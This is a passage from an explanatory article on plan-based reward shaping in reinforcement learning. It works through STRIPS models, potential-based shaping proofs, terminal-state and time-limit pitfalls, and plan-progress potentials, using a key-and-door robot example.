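# Plan-based reward shaping with relaxed-plan heuristics and landmarks

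## What plan-based reward shaping is and what it needs

Plan-based reward shaping is a method for speeding up reinforcement learning with information from a symbolic planner. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by a number, the reward, that it receives after each action. A planner works from a written description of a task and computes in advance a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Plan-based shaping uses the same description to estimate how far the agent has got, and adds some reward when it gets further. The aim is sample efficiency, which means learning good behaviour in fewer steps in the environment.

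The method suits tasks with a sparse reward, one that comes only at the goal. For example, a robot is in a building with three rooms in a row, A, B and C. It starts in B, the key is in A, and the door between B and C is locked. The robot succeeds when it is in C holding the key, and it receives a reward of 1 at that moment and 0 at every other. Until it first succeeds by chance, every attempt has a total reward of 0, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring an attempt in which the robot picked up the key to one in which it only bumped into walls. Illanes, Yan and colleagues wrote in *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that learning from sparse rewards can take millions of episodes, where an episode is one attempt at the task.

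### Learning from a reward at the goal

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so the agent tries to maximise the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9 and a single reward of 1 for finishing the task, a robot that finishes in five actions has a return of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and one that takes seven has 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes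 action a in state s and then follows the policy.

The agent does not know the probabilities or the reward function in advance. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the best achievable Q-values from experience. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally a random one. Q-learning reaches an optimal policy in the limit as long as the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020, *Reward Machines*). This does not guarantee that it learns quickly.

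If the table starts filled with zeros, it stays unchanged as long as the reward and the entries for the next state are 0, because the bracket is then 0. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example with a column of three cells, a reward of 1 just below the last, γ = 0.9 and α = 1. The first episode that reaches the goal gives the last cell's downward move a value of 1. The second gives the cell above it 0.9, and the third gives the top cell 0.81, so value spreads back from the goal one cell per episode. In the key-and-door task, even when each move crosses a whole room, the robot needs at least five successes before its first move has a value above zero, because it cannot put the key back or relock the door and so cannot repeat an earlier stage within the same episode. Variants of the algorithm that replay stored experience, or carry a reward back over many steps at once,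 shorten this phase, but they also have nothing to carry back until the first success.

Suppose the robot picks at random among five actions (go to A, take the key, go to B, unlock the door, go to C), and an action that is impossible at the moment does nothing. Its first success then takes 40 actions on average, where 5 would do. That is still a manageable number, but a real robot has no single action "go to A". It has small movements, which mostly cancel out when chosen at random. A robot that steps forward or back at random from the closed end of a corridor takes on average n² steps to get n cells along, which is 100 steps for ten cells and 400 for twenty. In the key-and-door task, it has to complete three such walks, and grasp the key and turn it in the lock at the right moments in between, before it receives any reward.

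Some of this trouble can be fixed without a planner. Earlier analyses had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge needs at least exponential time on goal-reaching tasks, even when actions have deterministic effects. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that a penalty for every action, or a different choice of initial values, makes the same algorithms tractable. If every action is penalized, an action the agent has already tried looks worse than one it hasn't, so the agent keeps exploring. However, it still has to search the state space, and Grześ (2010), in *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, points out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe them. Systematic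 search of such a large space is still slow, and knowledge about where to look helps in a way that a step penalty cannot.

### The symbolic model

In plan-based shaping, that knowledge is a symbolic model, which describes the task in terms of facts and actions. The standard notation is STRIPS, which began as a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The usual file format today is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The definitions below follow *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001).

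A fact is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot is in A". A state of the model is the set of facts that are true, and any fact outside the set is false. An action o has three parts, each a set of facts: preconditions pre(o), add effects add(o) and delete effects del(o). The agent can apply o in state S only if every precondition is in S, and the result is

(S ∪ add(o)) \ del(o),

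that is, the old state with the add effects put in and the delete effects taken out. A planning task consists of the actions, a start state and a set of goal facts. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that leads from the start to a state containing all the goal facts.

Facts that an action does not mention stay the same. This convention is older than the modern notation. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, adopted it because an earlier system, based purely on logical proof, needed a separate axiom for every relation that an action left unchanged. The convention keeps models short. One general "load" action covers a whole logistics company, and Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, count 45 million concrete versions of it for 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

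The key-and-door task resembles a textbook example of theirs, in which a person must pick up the keys, unlock the front door and leave the house. Seven facts describe it:

- at-A, at-B and at-C: the robot is in that room
- key-in-A: the key is still lying in room A
- has-key: the robot is holding the key
- locked and unlocked: the two conditions of the door between B and C

"Unlocked" needs its own fact because a precondition in this notation can only require that a fact is true. The start state is {at-B, key-in-A, locked} and the goal is {at-C, has-key}. There are five actions.

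| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to A | at-B | at-A | at-B |
| take key | at-A, key-in-A | has-key | key-in-A |
| go to B | at-A | at-B | at-A |
| unlock | at-B, has-key, locked | unlocked | locked |
| go to C | at-B, unlocked | at-C | at-B |

The task ends in C, so the model has no action for leaving that room. The shortest plan uses each action once and passes through six states.

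| State | Facts that are true | Next action in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | at-B, key-in-A, locked | go to A |
| s1 | at-A, key-in-A, locked | take key |
| s2 | at-A, has-key, locked | go to B |
| s3 | at-B, has-key, locked | unlock |
| s4 | at-B, has-key, unlocked | go to C |
| s5 | at-C, has-key, unlocked | none: goal reached |

Seven facts allow 128 combinations, but only seven of those can occur. Six are on the plan. The seventh is {at-A, has-key, unlocked}, where the robot has opened the door and then returned to A. Any signal computed from a plan has to assign a number to that state too.

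### The labelling function

The agent observes coordinates, joint angles or camera images, which a labelling function has to translate into facts. The function is a program or a classifier that takes a state of the real environment and returns the set of facts that hold there. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it over a whole step, so its inputs are the old state, the action and the new state. For the key-and-door task, the new state is enough.

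Suppose each room is a grid of five by five cells, and the agent's state records its cell, whether the gripper holds the key, and whether the door is locked. With 75 cells in total, there are 75 × 2 × 2 = 300 combinations. The labelling function looks up which room the cell belongs to and copies the other two items. Grzes and Kudenko used the same kind of mapping in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), for a maze in which the agent collects six flags. The maze measures 13 by 18 cells, so there are up to 14,976 low-level states of position and flags. Mapping these to rooms and flags leaves 448 abstract states.

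After this reduction, all twenty-five cells of room B carry the same label as long as the key and the door stay the same, so a signal computed from the labels alone is the same throughout the room. The signal changes when the agent moves from B to A, but it doesn't indicate which way the doorway lies, so the agent still has to search inside each room. Shaping of this kind splits one long search into several short ones, and how much searching it saves depends on how finely the facts divide the task.

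Some facts are also missing from the current observation. In an office task used by Illanes and colleagues, a robot delivers coffee, but its low-level state contains only its position. The robot is carrying coffee if it has passed the coffee machine and has not been to the office since, which its current position alone doesn't show. The same problem would arise here with a robot without a gripper sensor. The designer must then add a memory to the agent's state. Otherwise, the process is not Markov, and one table entry has to represent two different situations.

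### The order of work

With the model and the labelling function in hand, the job runs as follows.

1. Write the symbolic model: facts, actions, start and goal. A planner can check it at once, because a model with a forgotten effect often has no plan or a silly one.
2. Label the states. Write or train the labelling function and try it on recorded states, before any learning depends on it.
3. Derive a signal from the model. For most methods this is a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that should be higher nearer the goal.
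4. Put the signal into the reward or into the order of training. With a potential, the agent receives r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) where it used to receive r, and the rest of the learning algorithm stays the same.
5. Train the agent.
6. Test it without the shaping. The extra reward is a teaching aid, and an agent's score should count only the original reward, here the 1 for standing in C with the key.

The methods differ mainly in the third and fourth steps. The plan-progress method uses the number of plan steps the agent has completed as the potential, so s3 has potential 3. A relaxed-plan heuristic estimates how many actions remain, assuming that actions never make a fact false, and the agent earns reward when the estimate falls. Landmarks are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that solves the task, such as has-key and unlocked, and the signal is the number of landmarks the agent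 has achieved. A curriculum does not change the reward formula. It trains the agent on one subgoal after another, first on reaching the key, then on opening the door. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks facts as they occur and gives rewards based on the stage of the task, so arriving at the door earns a different reward before the robot has the key than after.

A designer could reward the agent without a planner by counting how many of the goal's facts are true. In the key-and-door task this count is 0 in s0 and s1, 1 in s2, s3 and s4, and 2 in s5, so it does not change when the robot walks to A or opens the door. Grzes and Kudenko object more generally that a count of goal facts ignores how the environment works, including the order in which the agent can best achieve those facts. Preconditions and effects supply that order. They can also be reused when the goal changes.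 If the robot should instead end up in A with the door unlocked, the designer rewrites one line and runs the planner again, whereas a hand-made potential would have to be redesigned.

### Where the idea came from

Extra rewards for partial progress were common in the 1990s. Designers mostly invented them by hand, and some led agents to learn the wrong behavior. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known failures to rewards that were not differences of a potential function, and proved that rewards of this form leave the optimal policies unchanged. Designers could now add knowledge safely, but they still had to find a good potential.

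In 2005 researchers combined a STRIPS planner with a Q-learner. The planner shaped the learner's reward and replanned whenever events departed from the plan. Grzes and Kudenko simplified this in 2008 by running the planner only once, before learning, and turning its plan into a potential that shaped the reward of an ordinary reinforcement learner. Their paper introduced the name "plan-based reward shaping". Earlier users of reward machines had written them by hand, but by 2019 Illanes and colleagues were generating them automatically from plans.

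### Why learn when a model exists

A robot can't directly execute a planner's five-step solution, because a step such as "go to A" is not a motor command. From the start, Nilsson and Fikes separated an operator, which exists only inside the planner and changes a description, from the routine behind it, which makes the robot move. In their design, programmers supplied the routines. That is still sensible where good routines are easy to write, since the robot can then execute the plan without any learning. Reinforcement learning becomes attractive when a routine is hard to write, as when a gripper has to close on a small key at an awkward angle. Specifying that the robot needs the key before it can open the door is much easier than specifying the finger movements for picking up the key.

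The shortest abstract plan can also be a poor one to execute. Grzes and Kudenko note that most STRIPS planners ignore action costs, so a plan with fewer actions may involve a longer walk. An agent that learns in the real environment experiences the actual costs and can discover a better route. Suppose a spare key hangs beside the locked door, but the model has no fact for it. A robot that executes the plan goes to A every time, while one that learns may come across the spare key, find that it works and settle on the shorter route.

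The planning model can also be wrong. Aiello and Georgievski list among the assumptions of classical planning that actions have deterministic outcomes, that the start state is fully known and that only the planner's own actions change the world. In practice, a key may slip or a colleague may relock a door, and a robot that follows its plan blindly is then stuck. An agent with a policy has an action for every state, though the quality of that action depends on the agent's experience of the state. A shaping signal from a faulty model can still slow the agent down or mislead it for a long time.

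Plan-based shaping is useful when the designer has a partial model. With a complete model at the level of motor commands, including the probabilities and the reward, the designer could compute an optimal policy directly whenever the state space is small enough, and trial and error would add nothing. With no model, there is nothing to shape from, and the designer has to use general devices such as a step penalty or a bonus for rarely tried actions. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, describes a general trade-off between solvers, which handle new problems without training but need a model and time to compute, and learners, which need long training but then act fast. When he wrote, a simple planner that took half a second per move played Atari video games about as well as DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that had trained at length. However, the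 planner could test its moves in the game's own simulator, which reproduced their consequences exactly. The robot in room B has only the five-line description and must learn what it leaves out from its own attempts.

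## Adding a potential without changing the best policy

A planner's estimate of progress can be wrong, so adding it to the reward might teach the agent the wrong task. Potential-based shaping, which adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, avoids this. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with the extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. This property, policy invariance, holds for any bounded potential, even one that ranks the states in the wrong order. A bad potential can make learning very slow, but the best policy is still the best.

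The examples below use the number of completed plan steps as the potential, so s4, where the robot has just unlocked the door, has potential 4. The discount factor γ is now 0.99, and the goal reward is still 1.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Let x₀, x₁, …, x_T be the states an agent visits in turn. The discounted shaping it collects is

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

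The potential of each intermediate state occurs twice with the same power of γ, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. These pairs cancel, and the sum telescopes to

γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

If the process never ends, γ^T shrinks to zero, and because Φ is bounded the first term vanishes. Every policy that starts in x₀ therefore loses the same amount, Φ(x₀), and the order of policies stays as it was. Since the sum has this form on every single path, it also has it on average when actions have random outcomes. In terms of Q-values,

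Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ belongs to the shaped reward. The subtracted term does not depend on the action, so the best action in s is the same. Ng and colleagues obtained this identity from the Bellman equation, which expresses a state's value through the values of its successors. It holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it, by the same margin.

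The discounted shaping rewards over a loop of L steps from state s back to s sum to (γ^L − 1)Φ(s). If the robot carries the key from A to B and back again, it gains 0.97 on the way out and loses 1.02 on the way back, a net loss of about 0.04 after discounting. If the bonus rewarded the trip out but did not penalize the trip back, the robot could keep gaining reward by repeating the loop forever.

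The argument is about paths, so it holds however the agent picks its actions. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this to extend the guarantee to an agent that sees only part of the state. The potential can then use information the agent lacks, such as a map of the building.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the theorem's converse. If an extra reward depends only on the transition and preserves the optimal policies for all transition probabilities and original rewards, it must be a difference of potentials, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor or adding a constant to it.

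Some bonuses that are not based on potentials are also safe, although the converse is commonly read to mean that they are all harmful. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can find safe ones. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) mentions bonuses whose expected value is the same for every state and action. Bahrpeyma reviews newer methods that correct an arbitrary bonus with the agent's value estimates, although their guarantee depends on how training converges. The converse is still a good reason to use potentials in plan-based shaping, since the designer normally does not know the transition probabilities.

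### States where the episode ends

In most experiments the episode stops at the goal. The term γ^T Φ(x_T) then remains in the sum, and it depends on the state where the agent ends up. Grześ illustrates the problem with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first brings γ × 1000, and entering the second brings 100 + γ × 10, so the agent prefers the state with zero reward for any γ above 10/99.

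The original theorem avoids this problem because it concerns processes that never end, though they may reach an absorbing state that the agent cannot leave. In such a state, the agent receives a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ at every step, and over time these rewards exactly cancel the potential it gained on arrival. A program that stops at the goal omits them. Setting Φ to zero in every terminal state fixes this by making the whole correction on the last step. Grześ's 2010 thesis had proposed making the last shaping reward zero instead, but this leaves the same problem one step earlier, because the states just before the end can differ in potential.

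With zero potential at the goal, the robot that follows the plan receives 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 for its first four actions. For the fifth it receives 1 + 0 − 4 = −3. The discounted total is 0.96, the same as without shaping. A correct implementation produces this −3, even though it looks odd.

The one exception is when γ = 1 and every episode ends in some goal. Grześ shows that all goals may then share the same non-zero potential, because every policy gains the same constant. With discounting, the constant acts like a larger reward for finishing. That is harmless in the key-and-door task, but it could change the best policy in a task where the agent has to weigh that reward against energy use or risk. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero terminal potentials, giving up the guarantee of an unchanged best policy for a stronger effect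 on learning speed.

### Time limits

A time limit leaves the same kind of remainder, but it is easier to overlook. Suppose the designer sets the goal's potential to zero and stops every episode after 50 steps so that a lost robot can start again. One robot follows the plan and has a return of 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96. Another fetches the key, unlocks the door and then bumps into a wall in room B until time runs out. It never receives the goal reward, but its shaping rewards add up to 0.99⁵⁰ × 4 ≈ 2.42, which reverses the order of the two policies.

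When the second robot unlocks the door, it has collected 0.99⁴ × 4 ≈ 3.84 in discounted shaping. Each further step of waiting gives it a shaping reward of −0.04. In an endless episode, these discounted penalties would total 3.84 and cancel what it had collected, but the episode is cut off when they have cancelled only 1.42. The limit would have to be at least 142 steps for finishing to give a higher return than waiting.

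One fix, which Grześ recommends, is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a cut-off. A state where one episode stops keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The waiting robot's last shaping reward is then −4 and its total is 0, so the robot that finishes has the higher total again.

The other repair is bootstrapping. At the cut-off, the learning algorithm adds its estimate of what the agent would have earned if the episode had continued. This has to be the value under the shaped reward, which is V(s4) − 4. The total for the waiting robot becomes

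γ⁵⁰ × 4 + γ⁵⁰ × (V(s4) − 4) = γ⁵⁰ V(s4).

The robot is one action from the goal, so V(s4) is at most 1. The total is therefore at most 0.605, which is again below 0.96.

An implementer should use only one of these repairs. Setting the potential to zero and also bootstrapping from the shaped value leaves a remainder of −γ^T Φ(x_T). With accurate estimates, the robot at the unlocked door would score 0.605 × (1 − 4) ≈ −1.8, while a robot that had stayed at the start would score about 0.58, so the agent would be penalized for making progress.

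Published advice differs on whether the potential should be zero at cut-offs. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, set it to zero there, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep it and rely on bootstrapping. Either can be right, depending on what the time limit means. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. If the limit is part of the task, as for a robot whose battery lasts exactly 50 steps, the cut-off is a true ending and the agent's state must include the remaining time. Without it, the penalty for waiting in s4 is 0.04 on most steps but 4 at the cut-off, and the agent can't observe why. If the limit only serves to restart training, the algorithm should bootstrap. The robot in the three rooms has no deadline, so bootstrapping suits it better.

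Current software distinguishes termination from truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard library of learning environments that sends separate signals for termination, which depends on the state, and truncation, which depends on the clock. Its predecessor did not separate them clearly. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for training on graphics processors, uses a value of zero after termination and a supplied continuation value after truncation. It also avoids taking the continuation value from the next entry in a memory buffer that holds several episodes. After a cut-off, that entry is the start of the next episode, so neither its value nor its potential can stand in for that of the missing continuation. Using the wrong potential would be hard to notice in the key-and-door task, because the start has potential 0 and the faulty program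 would zero the potential by accident.

The discount factor in F must also equal the one in the learning rule, or the pairs do not cancel.

### Shaping as a better first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners. The first starts with a table Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping. The second starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping. If both have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts throughout.

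The proof is by induction. Write Δ(s, a) for the change in an entry so far, and suppose that the changes have been equal up to now. The second learner's next correction is proportional to

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a).

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum. The expression then contains the first learner's shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the two corrections are equal. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that picks actions by differences between Q-values, such as taking the best action with occasional random ones, therefore behaves identically in both learners.

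Someone who stores values in a table can initialize it with the potential and leave the reward unchanged. A neural network has no table to fill, so shaping is the practical option, although Bahrpeyma warns that the exact equivalence between shaping and initialization does not hold for such learners. The equivalence also gives another reason to set the potential to zero at terminal states, because their value is zero by definition and their initial value must match it.

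Without shaping, the robot in the previous example needed at least five successes before its first move had a value above zero. With shaping, "go to A" earns 0.99 the first time the robot tries it, while a useless action in s0 earns 0. The robot therefore has guidance before its first success, and experience gradually corrects that guidance.

Initial values can also be far too high. The plan-step potential corresponds to an initial value of 4 for every action in s4, where the true optimum is 1. If the unshaped learner starts from these values with a learning rate of 1, its first success lowers the entry for "go to C" from 4 to 1. The entry for bumping into the wall, which does nothing, is still 4, and each attempt multiplies it by only 0.99. The robot would have to bump into the wall 138 times before "go to C" had the highest value again. Müller and Kudenko derive bounds that rule this out.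 With zero initial Q-values and a goal reward of 1, the potentials should lie between 0 and 1. Dividing the plan step by five achieves this, but it would also have hidden the time-limit error, since the waiting robot would have kept only 0.48.

### Potentials that change during training

A planner may replan, or a designer may want to improve the potential as training data comes in. Researchers had assumed that the potential must settle before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. The shaping reward has to be

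F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. Each state then has the same number on arrival and on departure, so the pairs cancel as before, and the total is minus the first potential, as long as the potentials stay bounded or the last one is zero.

Suppose the robot arrives in s3 while its potential is 3, and a new plan then lowers it to 1. When the robot leaves, the program must still subtract 3. If it subtracts 1, the robot keeps a discounted gain of 2 from the change of plan, and an agent whose own actions trigger replanning could learn to collect this gain repeatedly.

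The equivalence with initial Q-values no longer holds when the potential changes during training, because a table filled at the start cannot include later changes. Bahrpeyma points out that when an algorithm learns again from stored transitions, combining an old departure potential with a recomputed arrival potential breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both from the current potential is sound at that moment, but the learner then faces a slightly different problem after every update to the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 1999 guarantee with zero terminal potentials, and on its extension to changing potentials, to keep revising its potential throughout training.

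### Potentials that depend on history

Progress along a plan often depends on what has happened earlier. Suppose the potential is the number of the furthest plan step the robot has reached in the episode. When the robot first picks up the key in A, the potential is 2. If it then carries the key to B and returns to A, the same facts are true as before, but the potential is 3.

*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the potential on the whole history h of visited states, with F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), and shows that the sum still telescopes, so shaping does not change how policies rank by return. However, the Q-values to be learned are now Q(s, a) − Φ(h), which depend on the history too. A table with one row for "in A with the key" has to average values lowered by 2 and values lowered by 3. If the robot tried one action mainly on first visits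 and another mainly on return visits, the difference in offsets would look like a difference between the actions. The agent's state must therefore include whatever part of the history the potential uses, in this case the furthest step reached. The potential is then an ordinary fixed function of the state, and the original theorem applies. The current state of a reward machine plays the same role.

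Each term of F must use the value that the extra variable has in that term's state. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model to score the agent's progress on its current subgoal g, and sets F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). The paper presents this as policy-invariant, but the potentials don't cancel when the subgoal switches. Suppose the robot reaches the key, where the old subgoal scores 1. The next step subtracts the new subgoal's score, perhaps 0, so the robot keeps a bonus for the switch. If replanning can bring the old subgoal back, the robot can earn the bonus again. The arrival term should use the new subgoal, which makes it γΦ(s′, g′).

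*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the approach to potentials that depend on an arbitrary set of variables in episodic tasks. Again, the term left at the end of an episode must not depend on the agent's actions. If the potential depends on the action itself, the Q-values shift by different amounts for different actions. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the designer must therefore remove the potential from the final Q-values before reading off a policy.

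### What can still go wrong in a single step

The theorem is about total returns, and a learner early in training reacts to individual rewards. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward for a step between non-terminal states into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The first part measures progress. The second part remains even when the agent stays in the same state, and its sign is opposite to that of the potential.

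Two natural ways of turning a plan into a potential differ only by a constant of 5. One is the number of steps completed, which runs from 0 to 4 before the goal, and the other is minus the number of steps remaining, which runs from −5 to −1. Suppose also that room A has a stairwell, and that falling down it ends the episode with a reward of 0. The table gives the total reward for single actions, including the 1 for reaching the goal.

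| Action | Φ = steps completed | Φ = −(steps remaining) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in A before taking the key | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Take the key | +0.98 | +1.03 |
| Fall down the stairwell before taking the key | −1 | +4 |
| Enter C with the key | −3 | +2 |

Adding a constant c to all non-terminal potentials lowers the reward of an ordinary step by (1 − γ)c and the reward of a step into a terminal state by c. The discounted return of every finished episode therefore drops by exactly c, so policies rank the same in both columns, and following the plan beats falling by 0.96 in each.

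The columns affect the learner very differently. A negative potential rewards the robot for standing still, and the reward is largest far from the goal. It also gives a large bonus for entering any terminal state, because the potential jumps to zero there. Falling down the stairs gives almost four times as much reward as taking the key. The bonus is no more than the robot would eventually have collected by staying alive, but an untrained agent has no estimate of that. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect in experiments. An unrepaired time limit makes the problem worse. A fall then has a shaped return of 5, and waiting at the unlocked door until step 50 has one of about 4.4, although both return zero in the original task.

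Positive potentials can give a negative reward for small progress. F is positive only if the potential rises by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99 and a potential that rises by 1 with each plan step, this matters only once plans reach about a hundred steps. With γ = 0.9, however, going from step 15 to step 16 of a longer plan earns 0.9 × 16 − 15 = −0.6. Waiting would earn −1.5, so progress is still the better choice, but an untried action with an initial value of 0 looks better than both.

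Müller and Kudenko therefore choose the constant to suit the initial Q-values and the ordinary step reward, so that only steps that raise the potential look better than untried actions. Their correction works for ordinary steps but distorts the reward for terminal steps. For example, in a task with a reward of −1 per step, zero initial values and γ = 0.99, cancelling the −1 requires lowering every non-terminal potential by 100. This adds 100 to the reward for entering any terminal state, good or bad.

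Even with a perfect potential, how quickly the agent learns depends on the starting values in its table. Ng and colleagues suggested approximating the optimal value function V*, because with Φ = V* the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one. If the table starts at zero, an untried action looks as good as the best one, so the agent has to try the alternatives to tell them apart. If the table starts slightly below zero, the agent can stop searching in a state as soon as it has found a best action there.

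## Rewarding progress along a plan

The number of plan steps completed is the simplest potential a planner can supply. The examples so far used it only for states on the plan. A working program must also assign a potential to every state off the plan, and scale the potentials so that they still guide the agent when the plan is long.

### From a plan to a potential

In the 2008 procedure of Grzes and Kudenko, executing the finished plan inside the symbolic model produces a list of abstract states z₀, z₁, …, z_g from start to goal. During training, the program applies the labelling function f to each low-level state s and looks up the result in the list. If f(s) is there, its position is the potential:

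Φ(s) = step(f(s)).

For the key-and-door robot the list runs from s0 to s5. It lacks only the seventh possible state, {at-A, has-key, unlocked}.

Zero, the obvious default for such a state, can trap the agent where the plan breaks down. Suppose the door to C stays stuck after the robot unlocks it, but a passage missing from the model leads from A to C. The robot in s4 has to go back to A. With a default of zero, this move gives a reward of −4, whereas each step in B gives only −0.04. Going back is still better in the long run because the robot later enters C for a full reward of 1. The detour therefore totals −4 + 0.99 = −3.01, while waiting in B forever totals −4. An untrained robot has no estimate of that later reward. If its table starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, one attempt lowers the entry for leaving to −0.4. If the robot's only other option is to bump against the door,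 it will do so about a hundred times before leaving looks better again.

Grzes and Kudenko instead give a state off the plan the same potential as the last plan state the agent visited. Walking back to A then brings a penalty of 0.04, the same as waiting. The total for the detour is still −3.01, but most of the penalty now comes at the end, when the robot enters C.

An agent can reach the same off-plan state from several points of the plan, so the program also stores the highest potential with which the agent has ever entered it. The full rule has three steps:

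1. If f(s) is on the plan, set the variable *last* to its step number and return that number.
2. Otherwise, compare *last* with the value stored for f(s), and store *last* if it is higher.
3. Set *last* to the stored value and return it.

The value stored for each abstract state can only rise, and never above the length of the plan, so it eventually stops changing. Until then, the program has to follow the rule for potentials that change during training. The published rule has no special case for terminal states, so an implementer has to set their potential to zero.

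### A maze with six flags

Grzes and Kudenko tested the method in the 13-by-18 maze of rooms and flags described earlier. The agent moves in eight directions, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal cell, however many flags it has collected. It then receives its only reward, which is proportional to the number of flags collected. One flag is in the same room as the goal. An agent can easily learn to take that flag and finish, after which it rarely explores far enough to find a better solution. The planner's solution has 16 steps and visits the goal room last.

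They trained two kinds of learner, SARSA and DynaQ, with ten runs for each reward design. SARSA resembles Q-learning, but it updates each table entry using the value of the action the agent takes next, rather than the value of the best available action. DynaQ also learns a model of the environment from experience and uses it to practise on simulated steps.

Without shaping, SARSA did not learn to collect more than one flag in any of the ten runs. With the plan potential, it learned to collect all six in some but not all runs. It did not learn to do this with a potential that only counted flags. DynaQ averaged 5.4 flags without shaping and collected all six in every run with the plan potential. In a deterministic maze, DynaQ can rehearse a transition after experiencing it once, so it already got much of the benefit that SARSA drew from the plan by making better use of its own experience.

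Most surprisingly, SARSA did worse with a potential covering every abstract state than with one based on the single plan, and worse even than with less informed signals. The maze has few enough abstract states to compute the value of each one directly, and the resulting potential rises towards the goal from everywhere, including states the plan never visits. To find out why it did worse, Grzes and Kudenko examined the first 50 episodes of one run. The agent entered 106 abstract states and 3,141 low-level states with the plan potential, compared with 202 and 6,876 with the potential over all abstract states. Because the second potential rose along many routes, the agent tried many of them but repeated none often enough for its value estimates to settle before those for the short trip to the nearest flag and the goal. The agent therefore learned the short trip.

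This explanation rests on counts from a single run, so it is plausible but not established. It fits the results for DynaQ, which can keep learning from a route without travelling it again and which did well with both potentials. Grzes and Kudenko suggest a compromise in which the abstract problem is solved, the best path is extracted from the solution, and only progress along that path is rewarded. This would still account for differing action costs more easily than STRIPS planning does, but a planner can handle much larger models because it does not have to list every abstract state. Relying on one path also makes the learner depend more on that path being right, and SARSA failed when the plan used a connection that did not exist.

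### Why long plans need a different scale

*Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) showed that a potential that grows by one with each plan step causes problems even in plans much shorter than the limit of about a hundred steps mentioned earlier, because the agent also loses a little reward on every step it spends looking for the next subgoal.

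Suppose the agent moves from a state with potential Φᵢ to one with the next higher potential Φᵢ₊₁, and then takes n further steps without reaching another subgoal. It gains γΦᵢ₊₁ − Φᵢ for the subgoal, and the k-th step after that contributes γᵏ(γ − 1)Φᵢ₊₁. The terms cancel as before and leave

γⁿ⁺¹Φᵢ₊₁ − Φᵢ.

This is positive or zero as long as

n ≤ log_γ(Φᵢ / Φᵢ₊₁) − 1.

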